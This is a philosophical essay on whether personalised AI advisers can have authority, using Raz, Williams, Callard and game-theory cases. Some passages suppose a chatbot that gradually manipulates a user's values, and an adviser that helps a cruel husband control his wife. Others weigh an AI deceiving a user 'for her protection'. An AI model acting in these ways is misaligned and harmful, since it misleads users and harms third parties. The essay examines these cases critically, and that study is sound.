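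Suppose a lapsed vegetarian wants to return to her old diet, and a host offers her meat. Her adviser reminds her of her aspiration, and she replies that it is wrong about her values. Lang offers three explanations. The adviser may have misunderstood her, or her values may have changed. Or she may still hold them and deny it, either because she does not know herself well or because of weakness of will, which is acting against one's own better judgement. Saying that she *never* cared about animals suggests that the adviser misunderstood her, and saying that she *no longer* cares suggests that her values changed, but someone making excuses might say either.

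Lang draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of weakness of will. A visitor with one day in a town may not have time for both a hike and a concert, but she can value both without contradiction. The vegetarian's two outlooks, however, directly oppose each other. From one, the taste of meat is irrelevant, and from the other it is a reason to eat it, so deliberation cannot weigh the two outlooks together. Lang thinks the adviser should normally support the outlook the vegetarian endorses on reflection, but should allow for exceptions like Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that this is wrong.

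Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user question each other and give reasons. The vegetarian doesn't have to justify her new values, but she should explain why the adviser ought to believe that she has changed. She has more to explain if the change is large, sudden and without an obvious cause. If the evidence is inconclusive, the adviser leaves its models as they are. It can require good reason before accepting a change, but it cannot overrule her decision.

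Co-reasoning may catch a lapse at the dinner table, but it is less suited to the surveyor's case, because her values changed slowly. By October she can explain the change fluently, partly because the chatbot supplied the explanation. Like Giubilini and colleagues, Lang recognises that an adviser's claim about a user may come true because the user believes it. He suggests that advisers should by default influence users as little as possible. He also points out that friends, advertisers and political campaigns already influence people's values.

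### Queloz's objection about power

In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, Queloz replied that Lang had neglected politics. Following the political theorist Judith Shklar, he argued that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils before achieving the greatest good. The evil he feared was that personalised advisers would help to manipulate people under conditions of unequal power. Co-reasoning does not make the adviser and user equal, because the adviser can always tell her that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions", and she may be unable to dispute what it remembers. His warning about turning injustices into private challenges would apply to the surveyor if she is tired because her firm understaffs every team, since learning to enjoy her evenings would not fix the understaffing.

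Lang answered in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025). An adviser built to his design would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could influence her through it only by choosing the basic assumptions it needs, such as rules of logic and a theory of how values change. He suggests that companies might disclose some of these assumptions. He treats making companies comply, and checking that they have, as a separate and difficult problem. As for the 132 occasions, he thinks strong evidence *should* be hard to resist. The user ought to take the same conclusion seriously if it came from thirty friends and relatives or a complete set of diaries.

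Lang thinks that whether personalisation makes people less political depends on what they already care about. He agrees with Queloz that preventing domination comes before helping people realise their aspirations, and that the public should be able to contest the norms that advisers follow. Queloz also wanted to recognise civic burdens that nobody can personalise away, but Lang replies that an adviser would no longer be personalised if it pressed a belief in such burdens on a user who did not share it.

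His comparison with friends is only partly convincing. Thirty friends can notice different things and correct one another, but the 132 records come from a single system that may have influenced what they record. If the surveyor decided in October that she wanted promotion after all, the chatbot could cite against this the dozens of free evenings she had taken on its advice. The difficulty of checking companies also matters more for authority than Lang's reply suggests. Even an honest adviser fails Raz's knowability condition if the surveyor has no reasonable way to check that it serves her rather than the company.

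### Aspiring to a value one does not yet hold

Some people want their values to change. Callard calls the work of acquiring a value that one does not yet fully hold "aspiration". In one example, a student who gets little from classical music takes a course in it because she has glimpsed something there and is dissatisfied with her taste. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration* contrasts this with taking a drug to reduce a craving for cigarettes, which changes one desire to serve another that the person already has. Aspiration is usually gradual. Thomason, in *Aspiration*, describes how people considering parenthood spend time with children and imagine having their own, so the decision to become a parent is only one moment in a longer change.

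Callard calls the aspirant's reasons "proleptic" because they anticipate a value she has yet to acquire. In a passage that Lang quotes, Callard says that one face of such a reason "speaks to the person she is now", while only the aspirant's later self will fully see the other. The student may go to a concert because she wants to broaden her mind, but she also hopes to hear what experienced listeners hear. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that these reasons are not internal, because learning to value something new cannot consist in satisfying values one already has.

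An internalist can reply that the student's S already contains her dissatisfaction and her wish to appreciate more. These give her a reason to attend the first lecture, and whatever she comes to enjoy there may give her a reason to attend the second. She need not have a reason at the outset to practise the cello for four hours a day. Callard and the internalist disagree about whether the value of the music gives her a reason now, besides the one that comes from her wish to appreciate it. Callard has a point that the student regards her present taste as defective, and so is not simply trying to satisfy it. But this does not show that someone with no wish to learn about music has a reason to take the course. An internalist can therefore accept that aspiration is rational, but has to reject Callard's explanation of why.

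Aspirants have particular reason to rely on a teacher, because they cannot yet judge their own progress. If a teacher tells a student to hear a quartet five times before deciding whether she likes it, the student may do better to comply than to stop when she gets bored. An AI could have authority over such steps under the same conditions. It could not make her love the music. She could also decide beforehand to keep going until Christmas and then reconsider.

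The surveyor was not an aspirant, because she had asked for help with promotion and did not want to care less about it. If she had told the chatbot in January that she was tired of being so driven and wanted to learn to enjoy her evenings, its advice could have served the motives she had then, even if she missed the promotion as a result.

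## Owen Wingrave and the cruel husband: people who lack the reason they are given

Callard's music student wanted to care about something she did not yet care about. Other people have no such wish, and nothing they already care about would lead them to form one. Williams discussed two such people, Owen Wingrave and a much less likeable man, the cruel husband.

Owen Wingrave's family presses him to join the army, which he detests. They insist that family pride requires it, since all his male ancestors were soldiers. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams imagined the family saying that there was a reason for Owen to join. They would not withdraw this if they learned that nothing in his motivational set, S, could lead him to enlist, because they mean that family pride is a reason for him whether he cares about it or not.

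In *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame*, someone tells the cruel husband that he has a reason to be nicer to his wife. He asks what reason, and the speaker answers that she is his wife. He replies that he really does not care. The speaker tries various other appeals but finds nothing in the husband's S that they could engage.

Most readers will side with Owen against his family and with the speaker against the husband. But an internalist, who holds that reasons depend on motives, cannot say that family honour gives Owen no reason because he is indifferent to it, and then say that the wife's unhappiness gives the husband a reason despite his indifference. It seems right that an AI whose authority rested on internal reasons could not direct Owen to enlist, but wrong that it could not direct the husband to be kind for his wife's sake.

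### The argument against external reasons

Williams's argument turns on how an unmoved man could come to believe that he had such a reason. It has six steps:

1. A reason for a man to act must be able to explain his acting.
2. Only something that motivates him can explain what he does intentionally.
3. An external reason is supposed to hold even if nothing motivates him to act on it, so only his *belief* in it could explain what he does.
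4. If he believes in it, he is already disposed to act on it, allowing for some weakness of will, and so has an internal reason. We therefore have to ask how he could acquire the belief.
5. Rousing speeches do not count, so the claim that he has an external reason must mean, roughly, that rational deliberation would give him the motive, whatever motives he started with.
6. If he could reach the new motive from his present ones, the reason was internal. If he could not, he has nothing to deliberate from, and the claim is false.

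Williams considered the reply that every rational person may have a general desire to do whatever there is reason to do. Once the husband believed there was a reason to be kind, this desire would move him even if nothing else did. Williams thought this only postponed the problem. According to the fifth step, the husband would have to believe that rational deliberation would move him to be kind. He needs some ground for that belief, and the general desire cannot supply one because it starts to move him only after he has the belief.

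Finlay (2006), in *The Reasons That Matter*, thinks the second step is weak because it assumes that a belief cannot move anyone without help from a desire they already have. Motivation is a matter of psychological causes, and a belief about reasons might cause a new desire. Finlay sees no proof, a priori or empirical, that this cannot happen.

He thinks Williams's view does better if we ask why a person *ought* to be moved. An imaginary woman, Annie, wants to jump off a cliff whenever she thinks of horses. The thought moves her, but it gives her no reason to jump. An internalist can explain why other considerations do give her reasons, since they bear on things she already cares about. Many externalists say only that certain facts count in favour of certain acts and that nobody can explain this relation in other terms, which would teach the husband who asks "What reason?" very little.

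### What an adviser could truthfully tell the two men

As Williams allowed, an adviser can criticise an unmoved person without claiming that he has a reason to act differently. If the husband mocks his wife in front of guests and enjoys her embarrassment, an AI can truthfully tell him that this is cruel, whether or not he minds. In *Not by Reasons Alone*, Manne (2011) defends internalism and argues that practical reason is not the master concept in ethics. If so, we lose less than we might fear if we stop saying that the husband has a reason to stop, because we can still accurately describe what he does to her.

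The AI can also tell him facts that bear on what he does care about. Perhaps his daughter has stopped bringing friends home and is looking at universities as far away as possible. If he wants her company, he has an internal reason to behave better in front of her. It is a poor reason, because it has nothing to do with his wife and would lapse once his daughter left, but the AI could truthfully tell him that he has it.

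In Benjamin Britten's opera of the James story, Owen's grandfather disinherits him. If Owen wanted the inheritance, an adviser could have warned him beforehand that he had some reason to enlist. That reason would have come from the grandfather's threat, not from family honour, and the adviser should not present one as the other. Owen also cares about courage. After a young woman calls him a coward, he spends a night in a haunted room, where he dies. An adviser eager to please the family might have argued that his desire to be brave gave him a reason to take a commission in the army. But he could want to be brave and still think war was a wretched way to show it.

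An adviser that accepted Williams's view could not honestly tell either man that he was irrational, or that he had a reason which nothing in his S supported. Williams called the claim that he had such a reason "bluff". He also suspected that people who seem to assert external reasons are often making an optimistic claim about internal ones, because they assume the man must care underneath. An AI could make that claim too if it presented it as a guess, such as "I think you would mind if you knew how she spends the hour after these dinners." If the husband found out and still did not mind, the AI would have to drop the claim.

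Telling a man that he has a reason may sometimes help to make it true. Queloz describes how Miranda Fricker developed this suggestion of Williams's. The speaker tells the husband that he has a reason to be kinder, which is false at the time, and the husband learns what the speaker expects of him. If he wants the speaker's respect, he may acquire the missing motive. This seems more likely to work for a brother or an old friend than for a chatbot, whose respect few people value. It might work on the users who called Claude "Master", but it is bad to tell a falsehood to someone who believes whatever the system says. The AI would do better to tell the husband that his brother is ashamed of him, if that is true.

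### Caligula

We may suspect that the husband cares more than he admits, so philosophers have imagined someone we can't suspect of this, the ideally coherent Caligula. He judges that he has reason to torture people for fun. He has made no mistake of fact or logic, and further reflection would not change his mind. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* traces the example to a 1999 article by Allan Gibbard about Korsgaard.

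Sharon Street is a constructivist who holds that facts about a person's reasons consist in what follows from that person's own judgements about value. On her view, Caligula has not overlooked any reason. In a 2009 article on what she calls ideally coherent eccentrics, she defended the conclusion most people want to avoid, that he would have reason to torture people. She argued that he would be far stranger than any cruel human being we have met, and that the rest of us would still have reason to stop him.

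Real cruel men are usually less consistent. A man might judge that he ought to let his wife go to her evening class and also that he ought to keep her at home. Street gives priority to the judgement that is more deeply his, which is the one that supports, and is supported by, more of his other judgements. In her example, someone with a nut allergy judges that she should eat a bowl of chili containing nuts and also that she should live a long and healthy life, and the second judgement takes priority. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* discusses cases where neither judgement is deeper. On Street's view, two flatly opposed judgements are not genuine judgements, so the person would seem to have no reason either way, which is hard to believe. Williams avoids this difficulty because he starts from motives, and two conflicting motives can each supply a reason. If the man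 is fond of his wife as well as jealous of her, an adviser can appeal to the fondness.

With Caligula it has nothing to appeal to. It could call him cruel, and he would agree.

### Attempts to give everyone a moral reason

If rationality committed even Caligula to moral reasons, an AI could base its advice on those reasons, and its moral authority might reach everyone. Korsgaard argued in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) that rationality does commit everyone to moral reasons. She thought people get their reasons from roles they identify with, such as mother, teacher or friend. They can give up any of these roles but not all of them, because a reflective creature cannot act without endorsing some reason for acting. A person who values her roles therefore also values the humanity that makes her need them. Korsgaard added that reasons are public, shared in the way the meanings of words are,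 so nobody can consistently treat only her own humanity as a source of reasons.

The husband could resist this last step. He can see that his wife's misery gives her a reason to want him to stop without admitting that it gives him a reason to stop. Chess players likewise understand their opponents' reasons without adopting them. Gibbard's Caligula raises the same difficulty, since he does not seem to contradict himself anywhere. The husband could also borrow an objection from David Enoch and ask why, even if being an agent did involve a commitment to morality, he should be an agent rather than something very similar that lacks the commitment.

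Julia Markovits, in *Moral Reason* (2014), tries to reach a similar conclusion from internalism. She thinks rational people must be able to justify their ends to themselves. If a man thinks his career or his garden is worth his effort because it matters to him, he treats himself as someone whose concerns confer value. Consistency then requires him to accept that other people's concerns confer value too, unless he can find a relevant difference between himself and them. The husband would then have an internal reason to respect his wife, and the argument would not need any moral truth independent of human attitudes.

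This proposal would suit an AI adviser better than the others, because the AI could take its user through the argument and let him look for a mistake. But a man may want his dinner on time without thinking that his desire confers value on anything. If he doesn't claim that his own desires confer value, he has no such claim to extend to his wife's. He may also reply that the relevant difference between them is that he is himself and she is not. Markovits would call this arbitrary, but it is unclear whether a person deliberating soundly from purely selfish motives would have to agree.

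Smith's hope that all ideally rational people would come to want the same things is risky for internalists who share it. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he held that our idea of a reason presupposes this convergence, so if it failed, there would be no reasons of this kind. Owen would then have no reason to stay out of the army, and no adviser could have authority over anyone by serving such reasons. Williams's less ambitious view avoids this risk because it allows Owen his reasons even if Caligula never comes to want the same things. People do come to agree on some moral questions after long argument, but most of them began with fairly similar upbringings, so this is weak evidence that Caligula would come to agree.

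Derek Parfit denied that reasons depend on motives. He thought that we always have a reason to want to avoid being in agony, and that nobody can define a reason except by using equivalent expressions such as "counts in favour of". Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, replies that we can probably analyse reasons for belief, since they are roughly evidence that the belief is true. He thinks it would be odd if we could not also analyse reasons for desire, because "reason" would then cover two unrelated things, like a word that meant either a number or a dog. Smith prefers Judith Jarvis Thomson's proposal that a reason to desire something is a consideration that supports its being desirable. On this proposal, the husband has a reason to want his wife to be happy if her happiness is desirable. He will ask whether that means desirable from his point of view or from anyone's, which restates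 the original disagreement.

As Finlay presents it, Parfit's objection is that internalism implies that people lack some reasons they plainly have, and that they have others they plainly lack. This objection does not depend on whether reasons are definable. Jill, for example, has a strong urge to ram a car that cut in front of her. She can admit the urge and still deny that she has any reason to act on it. Williams could sometimes answer that she would lose the urge if she thought briefly about the consequences, but he can't give that answer if the urge would remain.

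Finlay tries to keep what is right in both views. On his account, a reason is a fact that explains why something would be good relative to some end, and any end will do. Etiquette gives you a reason to be polite even to somebody you are rightly trying to offend. Likewise, the wife's misery gives the husband a reason to stop being cruel. But Finlay distinguishes having a reason from having one that *matters*, which depends on the person's concerns.

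On this account, an AI could truthfully tell the husband that he has a reason to be kind. But this would give it authority over him only if authority can rest on reasons that do not matter to the person who has them. If it can, an adviser could also claim authority to send Owen to the army, because the honour of the Wingraves is also an end and enlisting would serve it. To avoid this, we would have to count only reasons that matter to the person, and then the AI would again have no authority over the husband.

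John McDowell defended external reasons by denying that anyone has to arrive at them by deliberation. In *Might There Be External Reasons?* (1995), he compared acquiring a moral outlook to learning to appreciate an unfamiliar kind of music. Nobody argues a listener into appreciating it, but after enough exposure he may hear correctly what was there all along. Something like a conversion might similarly bring the husband to see his wife properly and recognise a reason he had always had. McDowell escapes Williams's accusation of bluff because he did not think that a man who fails to see such a reason must be irrational.

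However, the Wingraves could say the same about Owen. They think a proper upbringing should have taught him to see the point of military honour. To decide which of these conversions would be an improvement, we need a standard that does not come from either man's motives, so the adviser's authority seems to depend on something close to moral realism. Also, if the husband would see his reason only after a conversion, he can hardly find out beforehand, by reasonable inquiry, that an adviser serves it. Raz, whom Finlay counts among the externalists, could answer that a man with ordinary powers of reasoning can discover that his wife's suffering matters, however little he wants to.

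None of these arguments clearly succeeds against Caligula unless we bring in a moral standard from outside his own outlook. Most husbands are much more like Markovits's reader than like Caligula, and such arguments may well move some of them. But if an argument moves someone only because he already wants to be fair, it has shown him an ordinary internal reason.

### Authority over eighty choices out of a hundred

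An adviser that has no authority over a man's marriage may still have authority over his pension. Raz held that authority over a domain does not extend to any part of it where the adviser is known to fail Raz's conditions for authority, even if the adviser does better on average.

Suppose the husband brings a chatbot 100 equally important choices in a year. A choice is "right" here only in the sense that it serves his own reasons. Eighty of the choices concern money, work and health. The chatbot gets 90 per cent of these right, and he would get 70 per cent right on his own. The other 20 concern his wife. The chatbot assumes that he wants her to be happy, as most husbands do, so it gets only 10 per cent of these right, whereas he would get 80 per cent right.

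| | Right on money, work and health (80) | Right on his wife (20) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **He follows the chatbot on everything** | 72 | 2 | 74 |
| **He decides everything himself** | 56 | 16 | 72 |
| **He follows it on the 80 only** | 72 | 16 | 88 |

The chatbot gets 74 of the 100 choices right, and the husband gets 72. But he can easily tell which choices are about his wife, and once he knows that the chatbot fails on those, Raz's rule limits its authority to the other 80. If its mistakes were scattered among the 100 choices and nobody could pick them out, it would keep its slight advantage over the whole set. The husband would then have to obey it blindly to get 74 right, although a little more knowledge would get him 88.

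A man next door who loves his wife might ask the same 100 questions and receive the same 100 answers. For him, the chatbot could be right about 90 per cent of the choices in both groups and have authority over all of them. Its skill in understanding marriages is the same in both cases, but its authority differs because the two men care about different things.

### An adviser that serves cruelty well

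The chatbot's maker could correct its answers to the 20 questions it got wrong. Suppose a new version learns what the husband actually cares about, and is right about 90 per cent of the choices that concern his wife, while he is right about 80 per cent. She wants to take an evening class on Thursdays, and he wants her at home. He tends to give way when she cries, so the chatbot tells him to refuse to mind the children on Thursdays and not to discuss it.

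If he gives way because he pities her, then his S contains pity, and the chatbot has advised him badly by ignoring it. But if he gives way only because her crying spoils his evening, and he later wishes he had held out, then he conforms better to his internal reasons by following the chatbot. If the other conditions also hold, the internalist service conception allows the chatbot to have authority over him. Its directive would even give him a reason not to reconsider on Thursday, when his wife is in tears.

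This is the worst result of combining Raz with Williams. Raz avoids it because he took reasons to come from value. The wife's happiness is valuable, so the husband has a reason to care about it, and an adviser that helped him crush her would not be serving his reasons. Anyone who finds the result intolerable has a good argument for keeping Raz's account of reasons along with his account of authority.

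An internalist might answer that men like this are rare, and that we seldom know that someone lacks a motive. A husband who has lived with a woman for twenty years, and who might imagine growing old alone, will usually have some motive in his S not to torment her. An adviser would have to look hard for such a motive before concluding that he has none. This answer reduces the number of cases, but it doesn't apply to Caligula, who is assumed to have no such motive.

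One could also add a rule that no adviser has authority to direct anyone to do wrong. The definition allows this because it gives only a necessary condition. The rule fits Adams's view that an adviser would have no authority to order a murder. But if the rule binds the husband whatever he cares about, the adviser's legitimacy depends partly on a moral claim that does not come from his motives. An internalist could accept the rule and still avoid realism by treating it as a standard that the rest of us impose because we care about the wife. We could then refuse to recognise any authority that broke the rule, without pretending that the husband had a reason to do the same.

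Even without such a rule, authority over the husband gives nobody permission to harm his wife. It concerns what he has reason to do and which of his own reasons he should set aside, and it does not apply to her. She keeps every claim she had against him, she is free to leave home, and her neighbours have as much right to help her as before. Similarly, a gang may do well to follow a skilled burglary planner without argument, but householders are still free to lock their windows.

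The reply is correct, but the husband still has a reason to follow the directive, and the word "authority" makes that reason sound more respectable than it is. Here "authority" means only that he gets more of what he wants by doing as the chatbot tells him. Darwall would deny that this is authority at all, and even someone who uses the word more broadly should deny that it is *moral* authority. Moral advice would have to take his wife's interests seriously, and directives that did so would not serve his reasons. An AI moral adviser therefore has no authority over him about his wife, however well it understands him.

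### Persuading, warning, refusing and preventing

The AI can try to persuade the cruel husband without having authority over him. It can ask him to imagine the house after his wife has left, or describe an ordinary evening from her point of view. If he comes to care about her as a result, the AI may later gain some authority over how he treats her, though it could also manipulate him, as the chatbot may have manipulated the surveyor. A warning can work even if he doesn't come to care about her. If she has told him that she will leave, the AI can remind him that she probably means it, and he can weigh this like any other fact.

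The AI does not need authority to refuse, either. Declining to help the husband keep his wife at home does not give him a duty or a binding reason. He can still act without the AI's help, just as a man whose locksmith will not open a neighbour's door can still try to open it himself. The company that runs the AI has no obligation to serve everyone whose reasons it could serve, but it should make sure the AI refuses openly. If the AI pretended to help and gave him a plan it knew would fail, he would be relying on bad advice. There may be emergencies in which deceiving him would protect his wife, but the deception would then be justified by the danger to her, not as a service to him.

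Preventing him from acting is more serious than refusing to help him, because it overrides his will. It has to be justified by the harm he would do to his wife. Whether an AI should ever alert other people is a difficult practical question, since it has usually heard from only one person and may have misunderstood a quarrel. Its position is even harder if his wife is also consulting it.

A court has better evidence and can order the cruel husband out of the house. But on the internalist version of Raz's view, the court may also lack authority over him. If obeying serves nothing he cares about except avoiding the punishment it threatens, his reason to obey comes from the court's power. Most of us would still think the court was right to remove him. An internalist must therefore accept that people can justifiably coerce someone they have no authority over, as Street does when she says we would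 have reason to stop Caligula. Like the husband, Owen lacks the reason he is said to have, but his family has no comparable ground for forcing him to join the army, because he injures nobody by refusing.

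## Two neighbours and one adviser: people whose reasons conflict

A widely used adviser will often direct both parties to a dispute. The cruel husband, his wife and the couple next door may all use the same chatbot. On the internalist service conception, it has authority over each person only if it serves that person's own reasons, and serving one person's reasons may mean failing to serve another's.

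Suppose Nora and Ben live next door to each other, share a drive and a well, and consult the same AI. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when the AI can serve them both. The scores in the examples below show how well each outcome serves a person's internal reasons. A score of 3 for Nora need not be worth the same as a score of 3 for Ben.

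### The shared drive

A contractor can resurface the drive on Saturday or Sunday, as long as both neighbours move their cars on the same day. Nora prefers Saturday and Ben prefers Sunday. Each has to choose a day tonight, and they cannot reach each other. Nora's score comes first in each cell.

| | Ben chooses Saturday | Ben chooses Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora chooses Saturday** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
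| **Nora chooses Sunday** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Without guidance, they have to guess. In what game theorists call the mixed equilibrium, each picks a day at random, with odds that give the other the same expected payoff from either day. Here Nora chooses Saturday 60 per cent of the time and Ben 40 per cent. Nora then expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from Saturday and 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from Sunday, and Ben also expects 1.2. They pick the same day less than half the time.

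If the adviser tells them both to choose Saturday, Nora scores 3 and Ben 2. If it tells them both to choose Sunday, the scores are reversed. Either way, each does better than 1.2, and neither could gain by disobeying while the other obeyed. So if the adviser also meets Raz's other conditions, it can have authority over both neighbours, including the one who preferred the other day.

This depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Ben could have phoned Nora and talked her into Sunday, he would have scored 3 without the adviser, and he would do worse by following a directive to choose Saturday. The adviser also has to treat the neighbours as a pair. If it tried to get each client the best result separately, it might tell Nora to insist on Saturday and Ben to insist on Sunday, and both would score 0.

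Raz defined a coordination problem as a situation in which the vast majority "have sufficient reason to ..." the action that the vast majority is likely to take (quoted in Hershovitz, 2003, *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*). For Raz, what people have reason to prefer may differ from what they want, as in the case of the polluting riverside town.

Suppose an old man who lives behind Nora and Ben needs the drive to get his wheelchair to the road, and visits his wife in a care home every Saturday. Neither neighbour cares about this, and sound deliberation would not bring them to care. On Raz's view, the old man's visit still gives both of them a reason to choose Sunday, so the adviser should direct them to Sunday. On the internalist version, none of the reasons the adviser serves counts against Saturday. Because this version replaces the goals people should have with the goals they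 do have, it protects outsiders less than Raz's account does. More effective coordination can even leave outsiders worse off. Two shopkeepers who would otherwise compete might both gain by letting one adviser set their prices, but their customers would pay more.

### A refund to divide

The contractor does the job badly and refunds £1,000, without saying how the neighbours should divide it. Each wants as much of it as possible and cares about nothing else in the matter. Left to themselves, Nora would get £600 and Ben £400. If the adviser awards Nora more than £600, Ben loses out, and if it awards her less, she does. No division leaves both of them better off than they would be without the adviser, so it cannot have authority over both.

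Yet arbitrators seem to have authority in this sort of dispute. Rondel (2012) explains in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz wanted an arbitrator's decision to sum up the reasons that already apply to the two parties. If fairness gives Nora and Ben reasons whether or not they care about it, an arbitrator can consider who paid more for the work and who spent two days arguing with the contractor. But if their only reasons come from wanting a larger share, an arbitrator has no common balance of reasons to sum up.

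Few real disputes are pure conflicts like this. Suppose the alternative to settling is a legal quarrel that would cost £400 in total and leave each neighbour with an expected £300. Any division that gives each of them more than £300 is then better for both than the quarrel. They have a coordination problem again, because both want to settle and disagree only about the terms. An adviser could have authority over both if it awarded Nora £650 and Ben £350, though Ben might reasonably ask why it did not choose £500 each. Raz's normal justification condition guarantees each of them a minimum but does not determine which division above that minimum the adviser should choose.

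### The well in a dry summer

During a drought, the adviser tells both neighbours to take no more than 200 litres a day from their well. If both obey, the water lasts and both gardens survive. If only one obeys, that neighbour loses their whole garden while the other's flourishes. If both take extra, the well runs dry in August. We assume for now that neither cares about treating the other fairly.

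| | Ben obeys | Ben takes extra |
|---|---|---|
| **Nora obeys** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Nora takes extra** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about a district attorney and two prisoners she suspects of committing a crime together, which Pettit retells in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*. Whatever Ben does, Nora does better by taking extra. She scores 5 instead of 3 if he obeys, and 1 instead of 0 if he doesn't. The same is true of Ben, so they both take extra and score 1 each, although they could each have scored 3.

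The two neighbours would gain as a pair by following the adviser, whose directive is the best available plan for them together. But under Raz's condition, the adviser has authority over a person only if that person does better by trying to follow its directive than by not trying. Neither neighbour does, so the adviser has no authority over either of them.

Raz could describe the case differently. If the survival of Ben's garden is valuable, it gives Nora a reason not to ruin it, so the 5 she gets for taking extra overstates how well she conforms to her reasons. The case looks like a prisoner's dilemma when we measure the neighbours' motives, but it may be an ordinary coordination problem when we measure their reasons as Raz understood them. Internalists give up this description when they move from the goals people should have to the goals they do have, and that may be their greatest loss.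 They have to find something in the neighbours' motives or circumstances that makes obedience worthwhile.

They may share the well for years. Suppose each obeys until the other takes extra, then takes extra every summer after that. Let *p* be the chance, each year, that they will still be neighbours the next summer. Nora can expect a total of 3/(1 − *p*) if she obeys. If she cheats, she gets 5 this summer and 1 in each later one, for an expected total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Obeying is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. This works for neighbours who can read each other's water meters, but much less well for strangers.

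Nora and Ben could also install a meter that fines anyone who takes extra. If the fine takes more than 2 points from that person, each does better by obeying, no matter what the other does. Nora's reason to obey then comes partly from the fine, much as the cruel husband's reason to obey a court came from the court's power. But she and Ben both score 3 with the fines and 1 without them, so both have an internal reason to agree to the meter, whereas nobody has a reason to agree to be robbed. Pettit asks whether self-interested people ought to welcome the enforcement of cooperation. In this case they should, as long as running the scheme takes less than 2 points from each of them.

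### Fairness and free-riders

Nora might also obey because she thinks it would be unfair to take extra while Ben holds back. If this bothered her enough to lower her score by 3 points, she would score 2 by exploiting him and 3 by obeying. She would still take extra if he did, because she sees nothing unfair in that. If Ben feels the same way, each has reason to obey provided the other does, and mainly needs assurance that the other will. A shared directive can provide that assurance, so the adviser can have authority over both. But if only Nora cares about fairness, Ben will take extra, and Nora would score 0 by obeying instead of the 1 she would get by taking extra too.

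Williams ended *Internal and external reasons* with nine short questions and answers. Several are about free-riders, who enjoy a shared good without helping to provide it. He considered goods that need contributions from only part of a group. Suppose twelve households want a flood pump, which they can buy if eight of them pay £50 each. A purely selfish householder has no reason to pay if she is fairly sure that too few others will, because her money would be wasted. She also has no reason to pay if she is fairly sure that enough others will, because she would get the pump anyway. She has a reason if her payment might determine whether they can buy the pump.

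An AI adviser could affect this reason by collecting pledges. If it can truthfully tell her that seven households have pledged and the other four have refused, she has a selfish reason to pay. But a dishonest adviser could tell every household the same thing.

Williams thought people who are not purely selfish may have many reasons to contribute. They may want to express a commitment, as some voters do, or have a sense of fairness, which he summed up as "somebody, but no reason to omit any particular body, so everybody". He denied that such motives are irrational, and thought those of us with them have reason to encourage them in others. He also noted that fairness need not require everyone to contribute every time, because people can take turns. The adviser could keep a list, so that the four households that paid nothing for the pump would pay first for the next repair.

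None of this shows that everybody has a sense of fairness. Like the cruel husband, a householder who lacks one, and whose payment will make no difference, has no internal reason to do what the adviser says.

### Whether good results are enough

Suppose Nora and Ben have to choose a day for shared work on the drive, and they face this choice ten times. If the adviser always tells them Saturday, Nora scores 30 and Ben 20. If it alternates between the two days, each scores 25, and if they guess, each can expect 12. Both of the adviser's policies meet the normal justification condition for both neighbours, but Ben has a complaint about always being told Saturday, especially if nobody asked him.

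Hershovitz argues that this kind of complaint matters to the legitimacy of governments. We don't mind how a guitar teacher chose her exercises, as long as they help us improve. But we object when a government makes important decisions behind closed doors, even good ones, because excluding citizens disrespects them. He thinks the normal justification condition tests what an authority directs but not how it reached its decisions. A government could therefore pass the test and still be illegitimate, or fail it and be legitimate because its citizens had decided together through a fair procedure.

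He admits that this leaves what he calls the problem of losers. It is unclear whether people who voted against a law have bound themselves to it, or how far they must obey it. He also accepts that a fair procedure would lose its claim on us if it kept producing disastrous results.

Raz answered, in a passage Hershovitz quotes, that participation is valuable in itself, which may justify "putting up with some shortfall in other dimensions of performance". So Rondel seems to overstate the case in claiming that Raz cannot even entertain non-instrumental grounds for democratic authority. But Raz also held that democracy's legitimacy depends on its ability to deliver sound decisions. He pointed out that a voting system counts votes and ignores why people cast them. Someone may vote to abolish capital punishment because it is wrong, but the system counts her vote only because she cast it.

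One could reply that Raz's condition can take procedure into account, because if Ben has reason to want a say, he conforms better to his reasons by following an adviser that consults him. Hershovitz rejects this reply. He argues that if we counted every such reason, the condition would absorb any rival theory that turned out to be true, and so would be uninformative. He adds that the condition is about how well a directive helps us on the matter it concerns, such as which medicine to take, not whether we settled the matter in the way we had reason to settle it.

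The internalist version avoids the first objection, but it has the drawback of implying that procedure matters to an adviser's authority over Ben only if he cares about having a say, or would after sound deliberation. Hershovitz would presumably think this false, because excluding people can be disrespectful even if they have learned not to mind. Raz's independence condition doesn't quite solve the problem either. It protects Ben's interest in deciding for himself, but he can't decide for himself when both cars have to move, though he can want an equal part in a joint decision.

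### Rules that people accept for different reasons

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, in *Précis*, a summary of his book *The Order of Public Reason*, asks how free and equal people can demand that others obey moral rules when they disagree deeply about values. He answers that a rule has authority over all of them if each has reasons of her own to endorse it, even if their reasons differ. PPE Society's *Jerry Gaus* describes this as a "convergence" view, unlike the more usual "consensus" view, which requires people to agree about which reasons count.

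This is close to the internalist service conception. Baccarini argues in *Having a reason and distributive justice in The order of public reason* that Gaus was also an internalist about having a reason, since he thought a person has a reason if they could reach it by respectable reasoning. Gaus (2013) held in *On Theorizing about Public Reason* that moral truth about the rules of social life depends on what some group of people can endorse, so his account does not need moral truths independent of human attitudes.

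Gaus looks for rules that people could endorse by comparing each proposed rule with having no rule on the matter. Suppose Ben plays the trumpet at night and Nora has a baby. Without a rule, he plays whenever he likes, and she retaliates by mowing the lawn at six in the morning.

| Rule | Nora | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| **No music after 9 p.m.** | 9 | 2 |
| **No music after 10 p.m.** | 8 | 5 |
| **No music after 11 p.m.** | 6 | 7 |
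| **No music after 1 a.m.** | 2 | 9 |
| **No rule** | 3 | 4 |

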